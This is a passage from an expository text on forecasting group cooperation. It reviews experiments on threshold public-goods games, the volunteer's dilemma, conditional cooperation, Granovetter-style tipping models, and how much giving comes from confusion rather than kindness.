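Theory suggests that removing fear helps most when players expect the group to fail, while removing greed helps most when they expect it to succeed. In the earlier five-player game, a refund removes fear, which eliminates the tipping point at a contribution rate of 15%. The upper equilibrium stays at about 85%, because a player who expects the group to succeed still saves $1 by letting others pay. An organiser could remove greed instead by charging all five players $1 whenever the group succeeds. The tipping point would then stay at 15%, but above it a selfish player would gain by contributing even if nearly everyone else did too.

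This may be why refunds have had less effect than one might expect. Alberti and Cartwright report that changing the rules on refunding contributions or returning any excess altered the spread of contributions but had little effect on the success rate. They suspect that a refund matters more when the group needs almost everyone's money. A player who gives everything then has little to lose, since either the group succeeds or the player gets the money back.

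In some threshold games, players have reason to defect out of fear but not out of greed. In Konovalov and colleagues' groups of seven, where 70% of choices were cooperative, players who chose the safe option gained nothing from the others' cooperation. The same is true of people who press red in the red and blue button vote.

*Provision of Step-Level Public Goods* (Erev and Rapoport, 1990) tested groups of five that needed three contributors. Groups reached that threshold significantly less often when everyone chose privately at the same time than when they chose one after another. The last player in a sequence can see whether the group is one contribution short, whereas everyone in an anonymous mass-choice game has to guess how many others will contribute.

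### When missing the target causes a loss

In a collective-risk game, players contribute to avoid a loss, as countries might do to prevent dangerous climate change. Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2008. Six players each start with €40 and give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gives less than €120 in total, each player faces a known risk of losing all their remaining money.

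A player who pays an equal share of the target, €20, keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Meeting the target is therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. About half of the groups met it at that risk, and groups generally failed at the two lower risks.

Groups do much better when the loss is certain and they can announce their plans. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a similar game in groups of six. A group that missed its target was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Before the first and sixth rounds, players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Some groups knew the target was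 $120. Others knew only that it could be any amount from $0 to $240, and some of these received a narrower range halfway through.

| What players knew about the target | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

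Uncertainty reduced the average contribution by only about 15%, but it cut the share of groups that gave $120 from 90% to 30%. Looking only at contributions would therefore make the effect seem small. Groups in the second row still had about a 42% chance of avoiding the loss, because some possible targets were lower than $120.

Each row represents only ten groups. The rise from 30% to 70% in the last row was not statistically significant, and Hurlstone and colleagues ran the groups with a known target after the others instead of assigning them at random. The harm from a wide range is still credible because other experimenters have found it too. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, for example, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did especially badly when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was.

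A little uncertainty about the threshold can be enough to make a group miss it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this in groups of ten. Players exchanged proposals and pledges, then chose their contributions once. Each could contribute up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player, but everyone lost €15 if the group contributed too few.

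| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

The payoffs help explain why success collapsed between the second and third rows. The ten players can supply 100 cheap chips between them, and any further chips cost €1 each. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 145 to 155, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of a loss by 1 in 11. Including the 5 cents that the chip pays, this is worth €1.41 to the player who adds it, so a selfish player would buy it. If the range is 140 to 160, each extra chip lowers the chance by only 1 in 21 and is worth 76 cents, less than its €1 cost.

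Barrett and Dannenberg note that uncertainty about the size of the loss had not harmed cooperation in earlier experiments. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to whether players know the threshold than to whether they know exactly what they stand to lose. If the rules say only that "enough" people must contribute, success rates from games with a known threshold are probably too high to use as a forecast.

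### When one volunteer is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, where the threshold is one volunteer, theory predicts that in larger groups a smaller share of people will volunteer and the chance of getting any volunteer will be lower. The first prediction has some support, but the second usually fails.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested both in unusually large groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people made a single choice in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone received €10 if at least one person volunteered, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. With a benefit of b and a cost of c, the equilibrium probability of volunteering in a group of n is:

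p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

The table compares this prediction with what people did.

| Players | Cost | Predicted to volunteer | Volunteered | Predicted chance of any volunteer | Groups with a volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 22 of 33 |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 2% | 23% | 51% | 1 of 1 |
| 103 | €5 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 28% | 13 of 32 |
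| 15 | €8 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | €8 | 0.6% | 23% | 20% | 1 of 1 |
| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 20% | 1 of 1 |

About a fifth of players volunteered in most versions of the game, and the rate did not fall steadily as groups grew. Game theory's prediction was nearly right for groups of three at the lower cost, but about thirty times too low for groups of 103. The higher cost produced a clear drop in volunteering only in groups of three.

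Kopányi-Peuker ran only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but people chose independently and received no feedback, so the individual volunteering rates are more reliable than the small number of groups suggests. Luck probably played some part in the results for groups of 15 at the higher cost. All six of those groups had at least one volunteer, although a group of 15 has about a one in six chance of having none if 11% of people volunteer.

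Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which contradicts the theory. Ginzburg describes this pattern as typical of the experiments.

Goeree, Holt and Smith can explain the result by adding randomness to people's choices. Suppose each person has at least a 5% chance of volunteering, for whatever reason. The chance that nobody volunteers is then at most 77% in a group of five, but at most 0.6% in a group of 100. The equilibrium doesn't predict this drop because it is based on people adjusting so precisely to the size of the crowd that volunteering becomes extremely rare.

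The group of 103 succeeded, but about 22 people paid €5 each when one would have been enough, so the group spent around €105 more than necessary. A large crowd will almost certainly produce a few volunteers when the cost is moderate. Predicting how many people will volunteer is harder, and the equilibrium is a poor guide.

### When everyone has to cooperate

At the other extreme, one uncooperative player can spoil the result for everyone. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studied this with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort level, and the lowest level in the group determines everyone's benefit. Higher effort costs more, so any effort above the lowest is wasted.

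Everyone choosing the highest effort is an equilibrium and the best result for every player. Nobody can free ride, because a player who does less than the others also lowers their own benefit. The players were uncertain only about what the others would choose (Crawford 1997, *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*), but that was enough to make groups of 14 to 16 people quickly fall to the lowest effort when they repeated the game.

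Even a high cooperation rate is unlikely to be enough for a large group in such a game. If each player has a 95% chance of choosing the highest effort, the chance that all of them do is 77% in a group of five, 46% in a group of 15 and 0.6% in a group of 100. The calculation is the same as in the volunteer's dilemma but with the outcomes reversed, since a large crowd in that game almost certainly includes the one volunteer it needs.

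A refund can make a demanding threshold much easier to reach. In Alberti and Cartwright's experiment, groups of five that had to contribute 91% of their tokens succeeded in 71% of rounds, but players got their tokens back when their group failed. Alberti and Cartwright point out that without a refund, a game that needs everyone's full contribution resembles the minimum-effort game. Success is likely to be far rarer in such a game, especially in a large group.

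### Estimating the chance for a large crowd

There is very little evidence about large crowds facing a threshold. Kopányi-Peuker writes that experiments on group size in threshold games are scarce, and that the studies Croson and Marks reviewed had at most ten players per group. Kopányi-Peuker's largest group had 103 players, but it needed only one volunteer. Pereda and colleagues tested groups of up to about 1,000 players, but every contribution added to the benefit, so there was no threshold. In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, the same people played in groups of 5 to 40, but the benefit rose gradually until the group reached a critical mass.

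Recent experiments have not filled this gap. Hurlstone and colleagues used groups of six. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026) describes threshold games with two and four players. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes a game for pairs, in which each player earned a €10 bonus if together they correctly recycled at least 84 items, three-quarters of the total. A forecast for hundreds or millions of players therefore has to combine cooperation rates from large games without a threshold and success rates from small threshold games.

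A simple method is to start with the usual cooperation rate and calculate how often a crowd's actual rate would exceed the threshold. The following figures are for a very large crowd with an expected rate of 45% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Share of players needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99% |
| 40% | 69% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | Less than 0.1% |

These figures assume that the threshold doesn't affect people's choices, but Alberti and Cartwright's results suggest that it does. Players may contribute less than usual when they know the group needs only 20%, and more when they know it needs 60%, so the true chances are probably less extreme than those in the table. Nobody has measured how far a large crowd adjusts when its members choose only once, so a forecaster should move the expected rate only part of the way towards the threshold.

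In the 100-player game, 45% is a reasonable starting rate and the threshold is 50%, so 48% is a sensible adjusted estimate. With the same uncertainty of 10 points, the chance of at least 50 contributors is about 45%. That is within the 40% to 60% typical of small groups but below the 65% that van de Kragt and colleagues found among groups that couldn't talk. The step return of 6 is a reason for a somewhat higher estimate, but the lack of a refund and the all-or-nothing choice are reasons for a lower one.

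The estimate depends heavily on the expected cooperation rate. If the forecaster expected 42% instead of 48%, the chance of success would be about 25%, and at 54% it would be about 66%. When the usual rate is this close to the threshold, the evidence doesn't justify a confident prediction either way. A forecaster can be much more confident when success requires only a small fraction of the crowd to cooperate, or when it requires nearly everyone and there is no refund.

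## Allowing for what players expect of one another

Many people cooperate only if they expect enough others to do the same. Two crowds playing the same game can therefore cooperate at very different rates if they start with different expectations. A forecaster needs to know what players are likely to expect and how strongly those expectations affect their choices.

### Measuring conditional cooperation

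Comparing what players say they expect with what they contribute can mislead, because a player who has already decided to keep everything may say that others will too. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this problem by asking people what they would give in response to each amount the others might give.

The participants were 44 students in Zurich, none of them economists. After correctly answering ten questions about the rules, they played a one-shot public-goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. The student then filled in a 21-row table with what they would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens.

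A die roll then picked one member of each group. That member's table determined their contribution, and the other three gave the amounts they had chosen at the start. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. If the fourth student had entered 5 in the row for 6, they contributed 5 and the pool held 23 tokens. Any row could count, so students had a financial reason to take every row seriously. A selfish player would enter zero in every row.

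Half of the students were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average. Only four of these 22 matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less, and just 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Thirteen students were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Another six had "hump-shaped" tables, in which they roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

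Later studies used the same method, called the strategy method. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested another 140 students in Zurich. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, tested 232 American online workers. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports unpaid answers from 265 people in Hungary, most of them students.

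| Sample | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 Zurich students | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| 140 Zurich students | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| 232 American online workers | 79% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| 265 Hungarian respondents | 80% | 7% | 1% | 11% |

*Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave the same positive amount whatever others gave. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (Otsubo, Kido and Mori, 2026) cites this review as reporting that about 10% of people had hump-shaped tables.

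### What the types can and can't predict

The label "conditional cooperator" covers both someone who always gives a quarter of what the others give and someone who matches them exactly. When *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* applied stricter definitions, 43% of the Hungarian respondents matched the others exactly, 17% gave at least as much as the others and sometimes more, and 14% never gave more than the others and sometimes gave less.

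This matters most when players have to choose all or nothing. Eichenseer and Moser also had their 232 participants play a two-person prisoner's dilemma, saying what they would do if their partner cooperated and if their partner defected. 34% defected in both cases, while only 14% gave nothing throughout the contribution table. More than half of those who always defected in the prisoner's dilemma counted as conditional cooperators in the table.

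Eichenseer and Moser suggest that the longer task may have confused some selfish people into giving. People who would give a little may also give nothing when the choice is all or nothing. Of those who matched others closely in the table, 80% were conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with half of those who matched weakly. Either way, a forecaster predicting a choice between two buttons should expect more free riders than the contribution tables suggest.

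People also change type when the payoffs change. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2022), Gächter, Lee and Sefton had 138 Americans play eight versions of the game. Only 26% responded to their partner the same way in all eight, half of them as free riders and half as conditional cooperators. People were less likely to return cooperation when defecting paid more, and more likely to when it would hurt their partner more. Baader, Gächter and colleagues later concluded that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait and depends on how a game's incentives interact with people's concern for others.

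Types are steadier when the game stays the same. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment by Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok in which people played the same public-goods game three times over five months, and half kept the same type throughout. The proportions in the table above are therefore most useful for games with similar payoffs.

### How imperfect matching makes contributions fall

If conditional cooperators give a little less than they expect from others, contributions will fall over repeated rounds, even if nobody is a free rider. To test this, Fischbacher and Gächter had their 140 students fill in the contribution table and also play ten ordinary rounds. In every round, the students joined a new random group and stated how much they expected others to contribute. Contributions started at about 8 of 20 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens per round.

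On average, the students' tables followed this rule:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution

A student who expects the others to give 8 tokens therefore gives about 4.4. If everyone follows the rule and expects the others to repeat what they gave in the last round, the average falls from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settles near 1.7, or about 8% of the endowment.

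The actual decline was slower, partly because the students' expectations changed slowly. A student's new expectation was roughly 57% of their old one plus 42% of what the others had just given. The students also gave more than their own tables implied, especially in the early rounds.

Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to find which part of this process causes the decline. When simulated players matched their expectations exactly, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, so the way people form expectations can't be the cause. When the players followed the students' actual tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. Replacing the tables with the average rule produced nearly the same decline until the last few rounds. Free riders therefore speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it.

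This explains much of the fall in repeated games, but the experiment used only an MPCR of 0.4, so it doesn't show why giving hardly falls when the return is high. Closer matching at high returns would explain that. The jump in giving when Andreoni restarted his game also fits, if announcing a fresh start made players more optimistic.

### From individual players to a whole crowd

When players must choose all or nothing, a single number can describe a conditional cooperator. It is the smallest share of players they must expect to cooperate before they will cooperate themselves. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on such numbers in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He called them thresholds, but "required share" avoids confusion with the number of contributors that a threshold game needs.

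In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people decide whether to join a riot. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person who needed one other rioter instead needs two, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so the average willingness to join predicts the outcome poorly.

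To apply this to an anonymous game, suppose 20% of players always cooperate, 20% never do, and the other 60% have required shares spread evenly from 0 to 1. If everyone expects a share x to cooperate, the share who actually do is:

next share = 0.2 + 0.6x

If players expect 70% of the others to cooperate, 62% cooperate. If they then expect each result to repeat, the share falls to 57% and then 54%. If they initially expect 30%, the share is 38%, then 43%, then 46%. Each step closes two-fifths of the remaining gap to 50%, so cooperation settles at 50% whatever players expect at first.

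Now suppose the required shares of the same 60% follow a bell curve centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Few of these conditional cooperators would cooperate if they expected 45% of players to do so, but most would if they expected 55%.

| Round | Spread evenly, expecting 30% | Spread evenly, expecting 70% | Clustered, expecting 45% | Clustered, expecting 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
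| 1 | 38% | 62% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 43% | 57% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% | 20% | 80% |
| Eventually | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

A 10-point difference in what players first expect becomes a 60-point difference in how many cooperate, and 50% is now a tipping point. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the crowd would settle at about 28% or 72%. If it were above about 24 points, the crowd would again always settle at 50%. Differences between players' expectations have the same smoothing effect as differences between their required shares.

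In a one-shot game, a forecaster should normally apply the rule only once. Applying it again matters if people see polls or previous results, or if they think through how others will respond to the same expectations. Clustering is most plausible in a threshold game, because a known threshold of one half gives many players the same reason to cooperate only if they expect about half of the others to.

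Hump-shaped players withdraw when they expect many others to cooperate. If a tenth of the clustered crowd did this, cooperation would settle at 70% instead of 80%. Otsubo and colleagues show that such players may nevertheless help cooperation survive in the long run. In their evolutionary simulations, strategies that earned more became more common. With a steep, threshold-like benefit, free riders took over groups of nine or more when there were no hump-shaped players, but adding these players kept cooperation at about 56% in groups of 12.

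Some evidence suggests that real groups can settle at two levels. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions soon separated into a high path and a low path, and players rarely moved from low to high. Villages were much more likely to finish on the high path if about 60% or more of their players had given above-average amounts in the first few rounds. But generous people tend to stay generous, which would produce part of this pattern even without a tipping point.

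### Where expectations come from

In a repeated game, players learn from what others do. In a first or only round, they have to guess from experience of other situations, and their guesses can be too high or too low. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021) reports a German experiment in which people with €10 each expected their partners to transfer an average of €4.51, but the actual average was €5.94. The students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment usually gave less than they expected others to give.

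Players without experience may expect others to choose whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win a prize only if their partner named the same side. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Matching on tails would have won the same prize, but people expected heads to come to mind first and expected their partners to think so too.

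An equal split is an obvious focal point in a public-goods game. Among the Hungarian respondents, 34% gave exactly half of their endowment, 20% gave everything and 9% gave nothing. In a game with only two options, players can't give half, so they need another clue, which may come from the wording of the question.

People may also predict others' choices from their own, which psychologists call social projection. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Those who agreed thought that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought 33% would.

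It can be reasonable for players to project their own choice onto others. Suppose a player initially thinks every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and treats their own choice as one random draw from the crowd. They should then expect two-thirds of the others to cooperate if they cooperated themselves, and one-third if they defected. But if they have already seen 98 other people split evenly, their own choice should move their estimate only from 50% to 50.5% or 49.5%. Projection should therefore matter most in unfamiliar games.

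The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a different account, called team reasoning. A player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", works out the best plan for the group and does their part. Suppose two people each choose High or Low. They get $10 each if both choose High, $1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. High is the obvious choice, but in ordinary game theory, whether a player should choose it depends on what they expect the other to do. Players who use team reasoning can settle on High without first having to predict the other's choice, and they will expect others in the team to do the same.

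In a public-goods game, players who use team reasoning should give, even though each would earn more by keeping the money. The theory doesn't predict how many members of an anonymous crowd will see themselves as a team, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The experimental evidence is also divided. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments on coordination between strangers. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported a rival theory in which players guess what others would pick if they didn't think much about it.

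In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players in identical positions must all reach the same conclusion, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Since everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, he concluded that a rational player will cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. Unlike team reasoning, it depends on believing that the other players think the same way.

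The usual objection to this argument is that one player's choice doesn't cause anyone else's, so a player still earns more by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument also assumes that players are very alike, but the Zurich students, who all had the same instructions, ranged from giving nothing whatever others gave to matching others exactly. Most of the friends who played Hofstadter's game defected.

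Superrationality may still describe how some people think. In *Thinking through Uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had Princeton students play prisoner's dilemmas in which they sometimes learned their partner's choice first. Only 3% cooperated when they knew the partner had defected and 16% when they knew the partner had cooperated, but 37% cooperated when they didn't know. Conditional cooperation alone can't explain this, because it predicts a rate between 3% and 16% when players don't know their partner's choice. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people act as if their own choice could still influence the partner's, even when they know it can't.

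### Whether expectations cause cooperation

Cooperators nearly always expect more cooperation than defectors do. That doesn't prove that expectations cause cooperation. The same correlation would appear if people projected their own choices onto others, or if those who wanted to keep their money made themselves feel better about it by deciding that everyone else would do so too.

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee found signs of this in their 1977 experiment with groups of eight. They asked players and onlookers to predict how many people would cooperate. The players' predictions varied more than the onlookers', as they would if choosing to cooperate had led players to expect more cooperation and choosing to defect had led them to expect less.

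Contribution tables rule out this explanation, because players respond to contributions that the experimenter specifies. At least half of the people in each sample still gave more when others gave more. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, students whose tables rose more steeply also tended to respond more strongly to their expectations in the ten rounds of ordinary play, though the correlation was only 0.39. Some players may match contributions in the table because they misunderstand the game, since people sometimes do so even when the other players are computers.

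Another test is to change what people expect and see whether they act differently. Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-Social Behavior*, did this with University of Zurich students who were deciding whether to pay into two charitable funds. They told some students that 64% of students had contributed in the past and told others that 46% had. The contribution rate was only about 2 percentage points higher among those given the higher figure. Many of the students had made the same decision in earlier semesters, so they probably had settled habits.

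Papamichalis and colleagues found a much larger effect in Honduras. They used chance differences in who played with whom to separate the influence of other players from each person's own generosity. When the rest of a group gave one more lempira on average in one round, a player gave about one more in the next. The others' giving in the same round had almost no effect, which makes sense because players couldn't see it yet.

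Together these results suggest that expectations affect cooperation, but less than a simple comparison of cooperators and defectors would indicate. The effect is probably larger when players repeatedly watch the same few people than when they read one statistic about strangers.

### Why conditional answers can be too selfish

Even a carefully designed table may not show what people would do if they held the same expectation in an ordinary game. Columbus and Böhm compared the two directly in a survey completed by 1,088 people from a German online panel. Each person had €10 and could transfer any part of it to a partner, and the experimenters doubled the amount transferred. Participants stated what they expected from their partner, chose a transfer, and then said how much they would transfer in response to each whole-euro amount their partner might transfer, from €0 to €10.

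If the table measured the same thing as the ordinary choice, someone who expected €4 would transfer whatever they had entered in the row for €4. But people transferred an average of €5.94 in the ordinary choice, while their table entries for the amount they expected averaged €4.72. Among conditional cooperators, the gap came from people who expected between about €2 and €5. Those who expected more than half transferred almost the same amount in both.

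Columbus and Böhm think the table changes which social norm people have in mind. Giving half seems fair when people don't know what their partner will do, but when they can see the partner's contribution, matching it seems appropriate, even if it is low. They tested this in a second study by asking Germans how appropriate others would consider various transfers. Giving half got the highest rating when the partner's choice was unknown, and matching did when it was known.

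The second study supports the explanation, but its questions were about hypothetical players, and its main analysis included only people who expected half or less. In the first study, everyone made the ordinary choice before filling in the table, so some may have felt they had already been generous. The direction of the gap is more certain, because Fischbacher and Gächter's students also gave more than their tables implied, and half of them filled in the tables first.

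A forecaster who has only conditional answers should therefore raise the estimate for a simultaneous game if players are likely to expect less than half. The German results suggest raising it by about 12 percentage points. The same correction applies to the models above. If pessimistic players still give half because it seems fair, giving in a crowd with low expectations won't fall as far in the first round as the clustered example predicts.

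### Adjusting the estimate for unusual expectations

The usual 45% already reflects what first-time players normally expect of one another, so the existence of conditional cooperators isn't a reason to change it. An adjustment is justified only if players are likely to be unusually optimistic or pessimistic, for instance because they have heard how an earlier game turned out.

Suppose the 400 strangers in the earlier example would expect others to give 45%, but the organiser tells them that a previous group gave 70%. If they fully believe that their own group will do the same, their expectations rise by 25 points. The average table in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment implies that giving rises by 0.425 points for each point that expectations rise, or 11 points in total. The students' choices in the ten rounds imply a rise of about 0.77 points for each point, or 19 in total, although projection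 may account for part of that. The new estimate would be between 56% and 64%.

Players probably won't be fully convinced. If their expectations moved only 42% of the way, as the students' did after seeing one round, giving would rise by 4 to 8 points, to between 49% and 53%. A sensible estimate is about 52% after a single announcement, and higher if players have seen several similar results.

This method works when players respond gradually. If many of them will cooperate only if they expect the same minimum share of others to cooperate, a small change in expectations could have a much larger effect. A forecaster who thinks cooperation will be near either 20% or 80% should give a probability for each, because a single forecast of 50% would describe an unlikely result.

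## Checking whether players understood the game

Some players contribute because they don't realise that keeping the money would earn them more. Ben, for example, gave $10 because he thought the organiser would double it and return it all to him. Several experiments suggest that such mistakes account for about half of all giving in public-goods games. A forecaster shouldn't subtract that half from the usual 45%, because the players behind that figure probably made the same mistakes. But the estimate may need correcting if the new game is much easier to understand than a laboratory game, or if players will have time to learn.

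### Why every mistake counts as cooperation

When the MPCR is below 1, a selfish player's best choice is to give nothing, so any mistake means giving too much. Suppose 100 selfish players have $10 each. Seventy understand the game and keep their money, while the other thirty pick amounts at random and give $5 on average. The group gives 15% of its money even though all its members are selfish.

If the best selfish choice were $5, some of the thirty would give too much and others too little, and the average would still be $5. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, points out that when the theory predicts a choice between the extremes, as in experiments on competing firms, the results come much closer to the prediction. He suspected that the design of the standard public-goods game biased experiments towards rejecting the theory.

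### Paying players by rank

Andreoni tried to measure the mistakes by removing the reasons to be kind. He had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, with an MPCR of 0.5 and new groups each round. Forty played the ordinary game. Another forty received money based on how their game earnings ranked within their group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best selfish choice, but contributing could no longer raise the group's total pay. Knowing one's rank might change behaviour, so the last forty learned their rank but received their ordinary earnings.

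| Condition | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 56% | 48% | 27% | 44% |
| Told their rank, paid normally | 46% | 23% | 9% | 23% |
| Paid by rank | 33% | 9% | 5% | 13% |

The table shows the share of tokens given, but Andreoni based his estimates on the share of players who gave anything. He counted players who gave when paid by rank as confused. More players gave when they were told their rank but it didn't affect their pay, and he counted the additional givers as kind. The ordinary game had still more givers, who could have been either confused or kind. Averaged over the ten rounds, he attributed 33% of cooperation to confusion and 43% to kindness, with 23% unclear. He summarised this as about half confusion and half kindness.

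Confusion was much more common at the start. In round 1, 65% of players gave something when paid by rank, compared with 80% in the ordinary game, so confusion could account for 81% of the cooperators and 58% of the tokens they gave. These figures are more relevant to forecasting a one-shot game than the ten-round average.

Andreoni's method probably overstates confusion, because payment by rank is harder to understand than ordinary payment and kind players may still give under it. One student kept everything for the first half of the game, then gave everything to "give others a chance", and the method counted that student as confused.

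### Replacing the other players with computers

A more direct method is to have people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had 20 students play in groups of four people and 32 play with three computers each. The students who played with computers knew this, and knew that their own choices couldn't affect what the computers gave. They still contributed 29% of their tokens, compared with 53% among those who played with people.

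Giving to computers fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the tenth, while giving to people fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban concluded that fading confusion could explain the entire decline. But they had only five groups of people, and giving in those groups fell unusually little. Students playing with computers also saw their partners' contributions before each choice, while students playing with people could not.

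Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, removed these differences. They had 80 students play 25 rounds with people and matched each with a "twin" who played with computers. The computers repeated the choices of the first student's partners, so both twins saw the same contributions. The computers' choices were in a sealed envelope, which students could open afterwards to check that nobody had changed them.

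Confusion did not fade with repetition in this experiment. Players did give less to computers over time, but mainly because confused players took the computers' earlier contributions as a hint about what to do. When those contributions fell, confused players gave less too, without necessarily learning that giving nothing paid best. After the game, 30% of participants still couldn't identify the choice that would earn them the most.

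*Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) used the same method with Goeree and colleagues' handout of ten games. It also describes an earlier one-shot experiment by Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe with 85 Cornell students in groups of 21.

| Experiment | Given with people | Given with computers | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe | 18% | 10% | 54% |
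| Houser and Kurzban | 53% | 29% | 54% |
| Ferraro and Vossler | 33% | 17% | 52% |
| Cotten and colleagues | 35% | 27% | 75% |

The last figure comes from 53 students, so it is less certain than it looks in the table. Cotten and colleagues' experiment also raises doubts about the evidence for altruism. When the MPCR rose from 0.4 to 0.8, giving to people rose from 21% to 40%, and giving to computers rose from 11% to 31%. A model that estimates altruism from such changes implied that students would give up 4 to 16 cents to earn a computer an extra dollar. Some of the apparent altruism in Goeree and colleagues' original results may therefore come from players who saw the returns change and assumed they should change their choices too.

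The contribution tables that sort people into free riders and conditional cooperators have the same problem. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when their partners are computers. Some people who seem to match others' contributions out of fairness may do so because they think it earns them more.

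### Whether giving to a computer is always a mistake

People may bring social habits into games with machines. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023) had 41 men play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a supposed person, a computer and a roulette wheel. All three opponents followed the same program. The men cooperated about as often with the computer as with the supposed person, and about 40% more often with either than with the roulette wheel.

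This suggests that a computer is not a completely asocial partner. But the game was very different from a one-shot public-goods game, because the men moved first and the program often returned cooperation, so cooperating could earn them more. Houser and Kurzban also mention that players may give to computers to save the experimenter money or to avoid looking greedy.

A computer condition can therefore overstate confusion, or understate it if playing with computers makes the incentives easier to see. For a forecaster, the difference between error and habit matters mainly when the rules become clearer, because clearer rules might not stop someone who gives half out of habit.

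### Players who know that keeping pays more

If confusion explained most giving, people who understood the game would give little. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this with 93 students in Munich, in groups of three with an MPCR of 0.5. About half received standard instructions. The rest also read an explanation of why giving nothing would earn them the most, whatever their group members did.

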